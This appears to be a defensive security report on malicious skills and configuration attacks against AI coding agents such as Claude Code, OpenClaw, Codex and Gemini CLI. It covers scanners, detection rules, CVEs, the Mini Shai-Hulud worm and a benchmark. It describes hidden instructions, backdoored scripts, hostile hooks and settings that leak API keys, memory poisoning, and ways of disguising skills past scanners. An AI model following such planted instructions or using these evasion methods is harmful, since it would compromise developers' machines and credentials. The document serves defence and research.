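The simplest check for hidden text reports every comment and every invisible character. It would report the note about the template in the harmless skill. It would also report many emoji, because Unicode builds a symbol such as a woman at a laptop from two others with an invisible joiner between them. Persian and several Indian languages use invisible characters in normal spelling. The refined check, in Python, asks what the hidden text is doing:

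```python
import re

INVISIBLE = "\u200b-\u200f\u2060-\u2064\ufeff\U000e0000-\U000e01ef"
ORDER = r"\b(run|execute|send|upload|ignore|never|always|do not)\b"

def hidden_text(text):
    comments = re.findall(r"<!--.*?-->", text, re.S)
    orders = [c for c in comments if re.search(ORDER, c, re.I)]
    split_words = re.findall(f"[A-Za-z][{INVISIBLE}]+[A-Za-z]", text)
    long_runs = re.findall(f"[{INVISIBLE}]{{8,}}", text)
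    after_gap = re.findall(r"(?:\r?\n[ \t]*){30,}(\S.*)", text)
    return orders, split_words, long_runs, after_gap
```

`orders` keeps only comments that contain a word used to give orders. `split_words` finds invisible characters between two Latin letters. `long_runs` finds eight or more invisible characters in a row, which is enough to spell out a hidden message. It doesn't match the emoji for the flag of Scotland, which uses six. `after_gap` returns the first line that follows about 30 blank lines, which VirusTotal later found to be the most common hiding place.

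The harmless skill now passes, with or without the emoji. The rule would still flag a comment such as "do not edit this section" and would miss an instruction that contains none of the listed words. A full version would also cover Markdown's other comment syntax, as the pattern in the 157-skill study does. SkillSpector also checks for lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, which a reviewer sees but misreads.

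A scanner should run this check before it cleans the text for the YARA rule, because the cleaning removes the evidence the check looks for. The check would find few attacks on its own, since only 1.4% of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October count hid their instructions.

### How many alerts would be right

The collection of Liu, Chen and colleagues held 157 confirmed malicious skills and 98,223 others. On these, the imaginary scanner from the end of the previous section, which catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, would perform as follows:

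true alerts = 157 × 0.90 ≈ 141

false alerts = 98,223 × 0.05 ≈ 4,911

precision = 141 ÷ (141 + 4,911) ≈ 2.8%

At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to find 141 malicious skills. Half the alerts would be right only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless skill in 700. The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, but even if the true number were three times as high, precision would rise only to about 8%.

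Snyk reports that its three critical policies raised no alerts on the 100 most popular skills in the skills.sh registry. With a sample of 100, the true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, only about 5% of alerts on the larger collection would flag malicious skills, even if the scanner caught every one. Snyk also says it tuned its scanner to avoid false alerts on widely used skills, so the top 100 may be an easier test than the rest of a registry.

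Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate that the best static-only tool, Cisco's scanner, had a precision of at most 1.1%, assuming it caught every malicious skill. They also report that the scanner rated 10.7% of skills critical, which would give a precision of about 1.5%. Both precision figures are close to what the calculation above predicts.

The false alerts came from ordinary code and documentation. Cisco's rule for code injection matched every call to a function named `compile`, including the harmless one that prepares a text search. Other rules matched sample passwords in test files, example logins in documentation, and the standard command for clearing a package manager's cache.

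The paper contrasts this 1.1% with 99.6% for its own pipeline and calls that a 90-fold improvement. The comparison isn't fair because the 1.1% refers to a whole registry, where malicious skills are rare, while the 99.6% comes from a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. The pipeline had also already sorted the skills in the test. The malicious ones came from its 157 confirmed cases, and the harmless ones came from skills in which its patterns had found nothing.

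### SkillGate: patterns first, then a model

In July 2026, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, presented a scanner that runs at the moment of installation. When a developer types `npx skills add`, SkillGate fetches the skill, joins its Markdown files into one text and examines that text before the agent can load it. It works in three steps:

1. It searches the text for 530 patterns, 428 of them based on MITRE ATT&CK and 102 taken from Sigma rules. If nothing matches, it lets the skill through.
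2. If something matches, it cuts out the match with 500 characters on either side and sends up to 20 such excerpts to a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. The model answers "safe", "suspicious" or "malicious" and states how confident it is.
3. It blocks skills the model calls malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It sets suspicious ones aside for a person to review, or only warns about them if the model's confidence is below 0.5.

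A pattern match therefore never blocks a skill by itself. Yang and colleagues tested the design on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written for the purpose. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a set of 98,380 skills, 157 of which were malicious.

| Method | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 157 in 98,380 (calculated) |
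|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 87.5% | 9.8% |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| The same model on every whole file | 80.4% | 1.76% | 82.2% | 6.8% |
| Cisco, patterns and code analysis, medium severity or above | 47.3% | 17.4% | 21.4% | 0.4% |
| Cisco with a language model | 18.0% | 0.73% | 71.0% | 3.8% |

The model removes most of the false alerts. SkillGate missed about 35 of the 150 malicious skills. No pattern matched in 15 of them, and the model rejected a correct match in the other 20 or so. Sending excerpts instead of whole files lowered recall by about 3.5 percentage points, but together with skipping the model for two thirds of the files, it cut the text sent to the model by 77%. An average check took 0.8 seconds, which a developer would hardly notice during an installation.

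About one alert in ten would be right on a large registry, which is still far better than the alternatives in the table. False alerts would be less of a burden on one developer than on a registry, which has to scan every skill. Someone who installs 50 harmless skills a year would see a false alert roughly once every two years, and most of these alerts would only set the skill aside.

The false alerts were often documents with Base64 examples. Three runs on the same 1,500 files produced 7, 24 and 20 of them. The paper covers only attackers who don't know SkillGate is in use, and its malicious skills were not taken from real campaigns, so recall could be lower in practice. The check at installation reads only Markdown files, so a skill with a harmless `SKILL.md` and a backdoor in its Python script, like the better-polymarket skill on ClawHub, would probably pass.

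### Program analysis across instructions and code

Some attacks look harmless when the instructions and the script are read separately, so a scanner can detect them only by reading the two together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for doing this. Its example is a PowerPoint skill with an upload disguised as a backup, a change that Schmotz and colleagues had demonstrated in 2025. Many legitimate skills make backups and many legitimate scripts upload files, so neither is suspicious alone.

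Their scanner, SCS, first has a language model translate the instructions into simple program statements. The model may use only a short list of operations, such as reading a file, running a script or sending data, and it leaves out sentences that describe no such action. Software then checks the statements for errors and returns faulty ones to the model. SCS also parses the bundled scripts and joins everything into one graph of which step uses the result of which other step. In simplified form, the PowerPoint skill becomes:

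```
deck = run_script("pack.py", folder)     # from SKILL.md
run_script("file_backup.py", deck)       # from SKILL.md
data = read_file(deck)                   # from file_backup.py
http_post(outside_server, data)          # from file_backup.py
```

Each value in the graph carries three labels: how far its source can be trusted (t, from 0 for trusted to 3 for untrusted), how sensitive it is (s, from 0 for public to 4 for secret), and which operations produced it (c). When a step combines two values, the result takes the worse label in each respect:

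(t₁, s₁, c₁) combined with (t₂, s₂, c₂) = (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), c₁ ∪ c₂)

If a script pastes a secret key into text from an unknown website, SCS labels the result both secret and untrusted. It passes these labels along the graph until they stop changing, then applies fixed rules. It raises an alert for data theft if a value with a sensitivity of 3 or more reaches a network operation, and for covert execution if a value that came from hidden encoding reaches a command. SCS relies on the model for a verdict only when an instruction seems to tell the agent to override its safeguards, because the same words may be part of a warning.

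A fixed rule makes it possible to trace why an alert appeared, but the result still depends on an accurate translation. Zhao and colleagues tested the translation on 400 instruction steps from real skills, and five models each translated 92.5 to 94.5% of the steps correctly. If the errors were independent, a ten-step skill would have about an even chance of a flawless translation, though an alert needs only the steps that carry the attack to be translated correctly. SCS also rates a file's sensitivity largely by its name and location, so it can miss a confidential document with an ordinary name.

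Zhao and colleagues compared SCS with other scanners on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. The figures are averages over the same five models. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and recall in the paper.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | 80.2% | 95.2% | 24% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner | 82.0% | 84.3% | 18% |
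| Cisco | 62.8% | 89.7% | 53% |
| NVIDIA | 63.3% | 88.2% | 51% |
| The pipeline of Liu, Chen and colleagues | 66.3% | 36.1% | 19% |

Almost all of SCS's lead over AI-Infra-Guard comes from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, because AI-Infra-Guard did badly with it. The two scanners did about equally well with the other four models, and AI-Infra-Guard was slightly better with GPT-5.4. SCS still has a practical advantage because it used less than a quarter as much text from the models. Zhao and colleagues left out Snyk's scanner because it depends on Snyk's servers and an internal database, so they could not run it under controlled conditions.

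The results for Cisco's scanner depend heavily on the step that merges findings. With a language model switched on, the scanner had a recall of 18% in the SkillGate test and about 90% here. The two tests used different skills, but they also used different thresholds, since the SkillGate test counted only critical findings as alerts. A scanner's published recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the severity setting. Independent tests later in 2026 found further weaknesses.

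SCS also scanned 66,157 skills collected from ClawHub on 20 April 2026 and flagged 2,473. Running the flagged skills and reviewing them by hand confirmed 627 as malicious, a precision of about 25% on a real registry. This is much better than the base-rate calculation would suggest, but two publishers, hightower6eu and sakaen736jih, had written 552 of the 627. Among the remaining 1,921 flagged skills, only 75 (3.9%) were malicious.

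VirusTotal had named hightower6eu on 2 February, and Snyk had named another of the publishers, zaycv, three days later. These two accounts had 374 skills in the April collection, so checking skills against a list of publishers already reported for malware would have caught about 60% of the confirmed cases without any file analysis. By 15 July ClawHub had removed all the malicious skills from the two largest publishers.

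## February to May 2026: rules that watch what an agent does on a computer

A scan before installation can't cover a package that a skill downloads later or a web page that the agent reads during a task, so defenders need rules that work while the agent is running. Elastic and Sysdig released several such rules between December 2025 and March 2026. Each rule depends on knowing which processes on a developer's machine belong to an agent.

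### Recognising an agent among other processes

Hernández and Lo Prete ran Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex on machines that logged system calls, and found that each agent looks different:

- Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. Bun and the agent's code come packed in a single file, whose location depends on the installation.
- Gemini CLI is a script that runs on Node.js, another program for executing JavaScript. The log shows the machine's shared copy of `node`, which may be running many other things.
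- Codex is a standalone program written in Rust, with its own path.

A defender can recognise Codex by its path alone, and Claude Code too if they know where it is installed on each machine. For Gemini CLI, a rule also needs the command line, because the script's name appears there.

Besides recognising the agent, a rule has to track the programs further down the process tree, where most of the work happens. In the ten-second session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured, five loops, each with its own shell, produced 64 program starts in a tree several levels deep. A rule that checked only each program's direct parent would have linked the shells to the agent, but not the programs that the shells started.

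Elastic (2026) handles this with a rule that searches the whole chain. It doesn't look for attacks itself, but picks out the alerts from Elastic's other detections that involve an agent:

1. It searches recent events for programs whose parent has the name of a known agent, or whose parent is `node` with OpenClaw's name in the command line.
2. It notes the identifier of each such parent.
3. It compares these identifiers with the list of ancestors that comes with every alert, and keeps the alerts where the two overlap.
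4. It groups these alerts by agent and raises a critical alert if at least two different detections have fired.

The Elastic version of 27 February 2026 lacked the fourth step, so a single detection was enough for a critical alert. By November, Elastic had added that step and raised the number of detections the rule ignores from four to nine. Both changes reduce false alerts, but an attack that sets off only one detection no longer gets the higher priority.

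The rule also searches only the last nine minutes of events. Suppose an agent ran a script that opened a reverse shell and has since been idle for an hour. If the shell now sets off an alert, the agent's identifier may no longer be among the recent events, in which case the rule won't connect the alert to the agent.

### Sysdig's four rules

Hernández and Lo Prete wrote detection rules that match what a process does, regardless of which attack caused it. The rules cover four behaviours in each of the three agents.

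**Installation.** This informational rule fires when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that looks like an agent being installed. A company that doesn't allow agents can treat the event as a violation, and other companies can use it to track which machines have them.

**Outside access to the agent's configuration.** This rule fires when a process outside the agent's family reads or writes in `~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` or `~/.codex/`, which hold login tokens, session data and settings. Stolen tokens can give an intruder more than free use of a model. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp, malware that received commands through OpenAI's API. An intruder with a stolen token could set up the same kind of channel without opening an account.

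**Reading sensitive files.** This rule fires when one of the agent's own processes opens a file it shouldn't need, such as a credentials file.

**Permission-bypass flags.** The rule looks for the flags that the Nx malware used, and fires as the agent starts.

Sysdig supplies the rules only to its customers, but they use standard Falco components, according to Carter (2026), in *Runtime security for AI coding agents*. Other Falco users can therefore write something similar. This illustration covers outside access to Codex's files:

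```yaml
- rule: Outside process reads Codex files
  desc: A program that Codex did not start reads its tokens or settings
  condition: >
    open_read and fd.name contains "/.codex/"
    and not proc.exepath endswith "/codex"
    and not proc.aexepath endswith "/codex"
  output: "%proc.exepath read %fd.name (parent %proc.pname)"
  priority: WARNING
```

`open_read` is Falco's shorthand for opening a file to read, and `fd.name` is the file's path. `proc.exepath` is the path of the program that opened the file. `proc.aexepath` applies the same test to every ancestor process, so the rule ignores anything that Codex started. The `output` line shows the analyst the program, the file and the parent process.

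The rule would also fire when a user opens the settings in a text editor or a backup program copies the home folder, so it needs exceptions. The exemption for Codex's descendant processes is a bigger problem, because the rule does not fire if a malicious skill's script reads Codex's token. Hernández and Lo Prete say they tuned their own rules on production workloads, but they give no rates for false alerts or missed attacks.

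Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is a public counterpart to the third of Sysdig's rules, and the query shows how much depends on details. It has three gaps:

- On Linux, Elastic's software reports only the creation of files, so the rule misses an agent that reads an existing password file.
- The process that opens the file must have an agent's name. If the model asks for `cat` in a shell, the process is `cat` and the rule doesn't match. Elastic has a separate detection for an agent's descendants. Gemini CLI doesn't match either when the log records it as `node`.
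- The description mentions SSH keys, but the query has no pattern for the usual names of private keys. It does list `known_hosts`, which is a record of the servers a user has connected to.

### Elastic's rule for OpenClaw's child processes

On 2 February 2026, the day VirusTotal described hightower6eu's skills, Elastic created a rule for programs that OpenClaw starts. In shortened form, the query in Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026) is:

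```
process where event.type == "start"                 // a program starts
  and process.parent.name : ("node", ...)           // its parent is Node.js
  and process.parent.command_line : ("*openclaw*", ...)
  and process.name : ("bash", "curl", "xattr", ...) // 15 names and patterns
  and not process.args in ("ip neigh show", ...)    // routine lookups
```

The rule uses two `parent` conditions because OpenClaw runs on Node.js. The process name alone would match every Node program on the machine, so the command-line condition narrows the match. The full rule also lists Moltbot and Clawdbot, OpenClaw's earlier names.

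The list of child programs includes shells, Python and less common tools that appear in attacks. `base64` can decode a hidden command. `xattr` can clear the marks that macOS puts on downloaded files, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. Attackers use `certutil.exe`, a Windows certificate tool, to download files.

The last condition excludes lookups that list the other devices on the local network. Elastic added it in March 2026, noting that the `ip` and `arp` commands made up 99% of the rule's noise. The March version compared the complete command line, including the shell's path. A later version compares only the command passed to the shell, so it works wherever the shell is stored.

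Elastic still rated the rule's noise as high in September, because the list includes shells, which an agent uses for almost everything. In the session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured, the agent started shells at a rate of 30 a minute. At that rate, OpenClaw would start 150 in five minutes. The rule runs every five minutes and can raise only 100 alerts per run.

The rule therefore suits machines where nobody should be using OpenClaw. Elastic's investigation guide tells the analyst to check that first, then read the child process's command line, check recently installed skills and search the conversation for prompt injection. Where the company has approved OpenClaw, the events are more useful as a record to search after another alert.

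The rule would probably have caught the better-polymarket skill, because OpenClaw had to start a shell or Python to run the skill's script. It would have missed the Mac version of ClawHavoc, which users started themselves from Terminal.

A rule for a rarer action should have better precision. detection.fyi, a site that collects published rules, lists a later rule that detects agents deleting cloud servers, storage or user accounts. It matches commands that the agent starts either directly or through its shell.

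### The agent's own files as a way in

An attacker who can change an agent's settings may not need to influence the model. Claude Code reads some of its settings from `.claude/settings.json` inside the project so that a team can share them. Anyone who can commit to the repository can therefore change how Claude Code behaves on colleagues' machines. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point examined what a hostile repository could do this way. They reported three flaws to Anthropic.

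The first involved hooks. When they opened their test project, Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder and said it might execute files "with your permission". They agreed, and a hook from the repository ran immediately, without Claude Code asking for that permission. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

The vulnerability publicly recorded as CVE-2025-59536 could be exploited without the user's agreement. A project can list MCP servers in `.mcp.json`, and Claude Code starts each one by running a command. By then the new warning covered these commands, but the repository's settings could approve the servers in advance. Claude Code started the researchers' test program while the question about trust was still on the screen.

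CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key. The project's settings could also change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust prompt, and every request included the key. The rest of the team could also be harmed, because a key gives access to all files in a shared workspace, including those colleagues uploaded.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | What Anthropic changed |
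|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks run without their own prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning when the project opens |
| CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No MCP server starts before the user agrees |
| CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No request goes out before the user agrees |

Both CVEs let the repository's author make a decision that belonged to the user, and the fixes return it to the user. But developers have good reason to trust their own company's repositories, and they tend to regard settings files as background information, so reviewers check them less closely than code. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that an attacker can hide a change to a settings file in an otherwise useful contribution.

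Attackers can also target an agent's memory. Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md` and OpenClaw's `SOUL.md` are ordinary files, so a log of file changes can show who altered them. But ChatGPT keeps its memory on OpenAI's servers. Hernández and Lo Prete cite a case in which a Google document planted instructions in that memory, which affected later conversations. No rule on the user's computer would have recorded the change.

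### Mini Shai-Hulud

By the time Donenfeld and Vanunu published their findings on 25 February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all three flaws. Two months later, a worm used the same settings file without exploiting any of them. Its first targets were npm packages for SAP's business software. According to The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026), it added a Claude Code hook and a VS Code task to every GitHub repository it could reach. The hook ran when a Claude Code session started, and the task ran when someone opened the folder in VS Code. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* dates this wave to 29 April. The Shai-Hulud series began in September 2025, and Snyk lists this wave as the first in the series to persist through a coding agent.

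The largest wave began on 11 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that TanStack, which makes widely used components for web applications, found 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages. Walton (2026), in *Mini Shai Hulud*, counts more than 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI, the public catalogue for Python. According to the security company StepSecurity, the worm stole the secrets of an automated build, looked up every package that the same maintainer controlled, and published infected versions of each. The infected packages had valid provenance because the worm had used the projects' real build systems. The Nx team had recognised the forged releases of August 2025 by their missing provenance, but that check would not have detected these packages.

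Beardslee lists five files that the worm wrote into a project. One was a copy of the worm, and two were copies of a short start-up script. The other two were settings files. `.claude/settings.json` had a hook that ran the script at the start of every Claude Code session, and `.vscode/tasks.json` had a task that ran it when VS Code opened the folder. The worm could steal credentials again each time the script ran, so a victim who replaced the stolen tokens but left the files in place could lose the new ones too.

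To clean up, Beardslee recommends deleting the worm's scripts and restoring the two settings files with `git checkout`, which normally brings back the last committed version. If the worm has already committed its hook to the repository, that version contains the hook too, so the victim has to restore a version from before the infection.

Settings files became more useful to attackers after 8 July, when npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default. The worm had usually started through those scripts. Yassin and Rapoport (2026), in *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier*, report that in less than a month a new campaign was relying on the configuration of agents and code editors to run its code.

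### The published rule for the worm

Beardslee published a rule in Sigma's style three days after the May wave began. Without its filters, and with shorter names, the condition is:

```yaml
condition: (claude_settings and writer)
           or (vscode_tasks and writer and install_parent)
```

`claude_settings` and `vscode_tasks` match the two settings files by the end of their paths. `writer` matches if Bun, Node.js or a shell wrote the file. `install_parent` matches if that program's parent is npm or has a path in a temporary or package folder. Beardslee adds this last condition only for VS Code, because many legitimate tools write VS Code tasks.

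The full rule also has filters meant to exclude Claude Code and code editors, but they have no effect. An event matches `writer` only if the program's path ends in a name such as `/node` or `/bash`, and such a path can't also end in `/claude` or `/code`. Claude Code runs on Bun, so if a log records its path as ending in `/bun`, the rule will raise a high-level alert whenever Claude Code saves its own settings.

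Beardslee advises using the rule only on developers' workstations, reasoning that build servers don't have Claude Code. That reasoning is too general, since Hernández and Lo Prete report that companies run coding agents in their build systems. The rule also needs Sysmon for Linux, a free logging tool. Sysmon's record of a new file includes the program that wrote it but not that program's parent process, so the logging system has to add the parent from an earlier event.

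The rule's largest gap is that it can catch the worm on the first victim's machine but not on the machines of colleagues who receive the hook from that victim. When a colleague downloads the infected repository, `git` writes the settings file, and `git` is not one of the listed writers.

### A stricter rule, and its exceptions

A stricter rule can start from the other end and alert on every change to these files unless the agent's family or a known program made it. In this illustration, `/opt/agents/` is where an imaginary company installs its agents:

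```yaml
title: Coding agent settings changed from outside the agent
logsource:
  category: file_event          # a file is created or overwritten
  product: linux
detection:
  settings:
    TargetFilename|endswith:
      - '/.claude/settings.json'
      - '/.claude/settings.local.json'
      - '/.codex/config.toml'
      - '/.gemini/settings.json'
      - '/.mcp.json'
      - '/.vscode/tasks.json'
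  family_program:
    FamilyImage:                # paths of the writer and its ancestors
      - '/opt/agents/claude'
      - '/opt/agents/codex'
  family_script:
    FamilyCommandLine|contains: '/opt/agents/gemini-cli/'
  installer:
    FamilyCommandLine|contains:
      - 'npm i'
      - 'npm-cli.js'            # npm, as some logs record it
      - 'yarn'
      - 'pip install'
  known_writer:
    Image:
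      - '/usr/bin/vim'
      - '/usr/share/code/code'
  condition: settings and (installer or not (1 of family_* or known_writer))
level: high
```

The two `family_` blocks recognise Claude Code and Codex by their full paths, and Gemini CLI by the script in its command line. Full paths are safer than names, because any program can be named `claude`. The two `Family` fields are not standard in Sigma, so the log collector has to supply them.

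The rule fires if a package installation is anywhere in the chain, even if the agent started it, because users often ask agents to install packages and the worm would then be the agent's descendant. Without an installation, the rule fires unless the writer belongs to an agent's family or is on the list of known programs.

Elastic names several legitimate causes of such changes for a similar rule, and an ordinary company will have others:

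| Who changes the file | Why | How to limit the exception |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in a text editor | Changing a preference | List the editor's full path |
| An editor extension | Connecting the editor to an agent | Allow it for that extension's set-up |
| The agent's updater | A new version needs different settings | Allow it during a planned update |
| The company's management software | Giving everyone the same settings | List its full path and account |
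| npm or Go | Unpacking a package that contains a `.claude` folder | Ignore the package folders, not the program |
| `git` | Downloading a shared project | Check the content of the file |

The exception for `git` is the hardest, because it covers both the normal way for a team to share settings and the worm's way of reaching colleagues. Ignoring `git` would lose those cases, and an alert on every download would be useless. A YARA rule can separate many harmless changes from those that let a repository act on its own:

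```
rule project_settings_can_act
{
  strings:
    $hook    = "SessionStart"
    $task    = "folderOpen"
    $address = "ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL"
    $mcp_all = "enableAllProjectMcpServers"
    $mcp_one = "enabledMcpjsonServers"
  condition:
    any of them
}
```

The strings cover the worm's two triggers and the settings behind the two CVEs. Many teams have good reasons to use these strings, so a match should send the change to a reviewer rather than block it. After that review, the file needs another only if it changes.

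The exemption for the agent's process family is also a weakness. A hook already in place and a malicious skill's script both run as descendants of Claude Code, so either could change another project's settings without an alert. A company can exempt only the agent's main process, but the rule will then raise an alert whenever the model edits a settings file through a shell command.

Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025) alerts when a program changes an agent's files and the same program path hasn't done so in the past seven days. It doesn't need a fixed list of known programs, which saves work, but it misses two cases that matter for the worm. It matches changes to existing files, so it misses a new `settings.json` in a project that had none. It also identifies a program only by its path. If Gemini CLI changed one of its own files through `node` in the past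 seven days, the rule won't alert when a worm uses the same copy of `node`.

The list of exceptions has also grown. In February 2026 Elastic ignored only lock files and a few GitHub Copilot files. By October the list covered logs, databases, caches, sessions and more than a dozen folders, including Claude Code's plugin folder. Plugins can contain hooks, so a hostile change in that folder would go unnoticed.

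### The behaviours in ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams label their rules with entries from MITRE's catalogues to compare coverage and find gaps. ATT&CK describes attacks on computers in general, while ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, with 16 tactics (an attacker's aims) and more than 80 techniques. The table follows the labels used by Elastic, Beardslee and Hernández and Lo Prete, except for T1552.001, ATT&CK's general entry for credentials left in files.

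| Behaviour | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a shell or script | T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| An attacker controls a machine through its agent | T1071.001, Web Protocols | AML.T0108, AI Agent |
| An agent opens stored passwords or private files | T1555, Credentials from Password Stores; T1005, Data from Local System | AML.T0055 and AML.T0085 |
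| An outside program takes an agent's tokens | T1552.001, Credentials In Files | AML.T0083 |
| A program changes an agent's settings or hooks | T1546, Event Triggered Execution | AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Someone plants instructions in an agent's memory | No label | AML.T0080.000 |
| An agent starts with a permission-bypass flag | TA0005, Defense Evasion (a tactic) | AML.TA0007, Defense Evasion (a tactic) |
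| A compromised package delivers the attack | T1195.002, Compromise Software Supply Chain | AML.T0011, User Execution |
| Text that the agent reads redirects it | No label | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |

The two rows without an ATT&CK label describe attacks on what the model reads and remembers, which a system-level rule can detect only through their effects. One of the labels Elastic gives its configuration rule, T1556 (Modify Authentication Process), doesn't fit, because the rule has nothing to do with how users log in.

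### What the system-level view shows and misses

The best argument for watching at this level is that many of the rules needed already exist. Hernández and Lo Prete note that rules for reverse shells, data theft and attempts to gain administrator rights apply unchanged to an agent's processes. An ordinary reverse-shell rule could have caught better-polymarket, and a rule for new SSH keys could have caught evilweather. The monitoring also runs outside the agent, so a manipulated agent can't turn it off as easily as it can turn off its own approval prompts.

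Data theft is harder to recognise this way. Reading private files and then sending data to an outside server would normally look suspicious, but a coding agent does this in every loop because it has to send what it reads to the model. The traffic is encrypted, so the main clue is its destination. The destination doesn't help against a channel like SesameOp's, which used the same OpenAI service as legitimate software.

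Some harmful actions happen mostly outside the user's machine. The malicious email skill that added a hidden recipient worked through the user's normal mail account. An MCP server on another computer can delete records there, while the user's machine shows only a connection to an approved server.

System events also reveal little about why an agent did something, so the analyst still needs the transcript. Later in 2026, some rules began to use events that the agents report themselves.

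Coverage also depends on the operating system. Falco's system-call monitoring works on Linux, but many developers use Macs. Beardslee's rule covers only Linux, while Elastic's rule for configuration changes covers macOS and Windows. A company that uses all three systems would have to combine rules to watch the same settings file on every machine.

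## June to October 2026: scanners fail tests, and skills are run in sandboxes

By June 2026 the large registries were scanning skills themselves. ClawHub used VirusTotal and a second check by a language model, and skills.sh used scanners from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits reported that it got malicious skills past all of these scanners and Cisco's, and that three of its four test skills took less than an hour's work. In July, *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 90% of 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive got past each of eight scanners once disguised.

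In both tests, the testers could scan a skill, revise it and scan it again. A real attacker also gets more than one try, because the scanner's code or its verdict is public. Some of the 1,613 skills may be harmless, since a detector had flagged them and Ji and colleagues call the labels noisy. That hardly weakens the result, which is about how easily a skill's author can make an alert disappear.

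### What scanners are still good for

Trail of Bits advises companies to keep agents that do sensitive work away from public registries and to build their own collections of approved skills. Each company then decides who may add or update a skill, and pins each skill to a specific version. An author can reword a skill until it passes a scanner, but rewording doesn't change who wrote the skill or who in the company vouches for it. But reviewing skills takes time, and reviewers make mistakes.

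The content of a skill's folder can't always show whether the skill is malicious. For example, Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files each contain a script, `soffice.py`, that makes the office program LibreOffice load an extra piece of compiled code when it starts. Malware uses the same technique to interfere with other programs. According to the script's description, LibreOffice needs a type of local connection that some sandboxes block, and the extra code works around this.

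Cisco's scanner rated this behaviour medium in one of its patterns but low in its language-model review, which accepted the explanation in the script. A malicious skill can offer an equally reasonable explanation, so a scanner that relies on explanations will pass some malicious skills, and one that ignores them may block Anthropic's. Knowing that the files came from Anthropic removes most of the doubt about the script. However, the script also loads a ready-made copy of the extra code if it finds one in the temporary folder, which is a risk wherever somebody else can write there.

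Trail of Bits also sent Cisco a change to Cisco's scanner. It adds a strict mode that rejects skills with files the scanner can't examine, and it extends the full code analysis from Python and shell scripts to JavaScript and TypeScript. Rejecting such files has little downside, because ClawHub already allows only certain file types and Trail of Bits says this doesn't meaningfully limit what skills can do. But the change doesn't address harmful instructions in a correctly formatted `SKILL.md`, and each additional programming language needs its own patterns.

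Scanner makers can reply that scanning is only one layer of defence, as Cisco's warning about clean scans implies. Ji and colleagues, whose tool competes with static scanners, still recommend them as "hygiene", meaning a quick first filter before a more demanding test. Companies still need to choose a scanner carefully, because the security company ESET found skills billed as security scanners that perform only basic checks, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

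### MalSkillBench: known malicious skills to test scanners on

Comparing scanners fairly requires a large set of skills that are known to be malicious. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 of them in *MalSkillBench*. They collected 703 real ones, and two researchers reviewed each. Registries had deleted some of these, which were recovered from the history of code repositories. Another 27 came from the scanners' own test files. A language model without safety refusals wrote the remaining 3,214 by adding known attacks to harmless skills, covering 108 combinations of attack method, type of harm and place in the skill.

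Guo and colleagues ran each generated skill before they accepted it. They put it in an isolated container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and asked for the task that the skill advertised. Monitoring software recorded system calls and file changes. A skill entered the benchmark if at least one of these checks confirmed an intended harm:

- Software compared the record with a list of expected traces, such as a connection to a particular domain or access to a particular file.
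- Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, read a summary of the record or the agent's answer and judged with at least 70% confidence that the harm had occurred.

Of 3,757 candidates, 85.6% passed, some only after revision. The evidence is strong for attacks carried by code, which typically left six or seven matching traces. Attacks that consist only of instructions leave no such traces, so verifying them depends on the model's judgement. Guo and colleagues also accepted skills when the agent recognised the attack and refused, so for these skills "runtime-verified" means that the attack is recognisable but doesn't prove that it works.

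They then tested nine scanners in twelve configurations on the malicious skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless. The table shows six of these configurations. The last column and the figures marked "calculated" were calculated from numbers in the paper.

| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 | Recall, 703 real skills | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
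| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% (calculated) | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, without a language model | 35.6% | 15–23% (calculated) | 9.6% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

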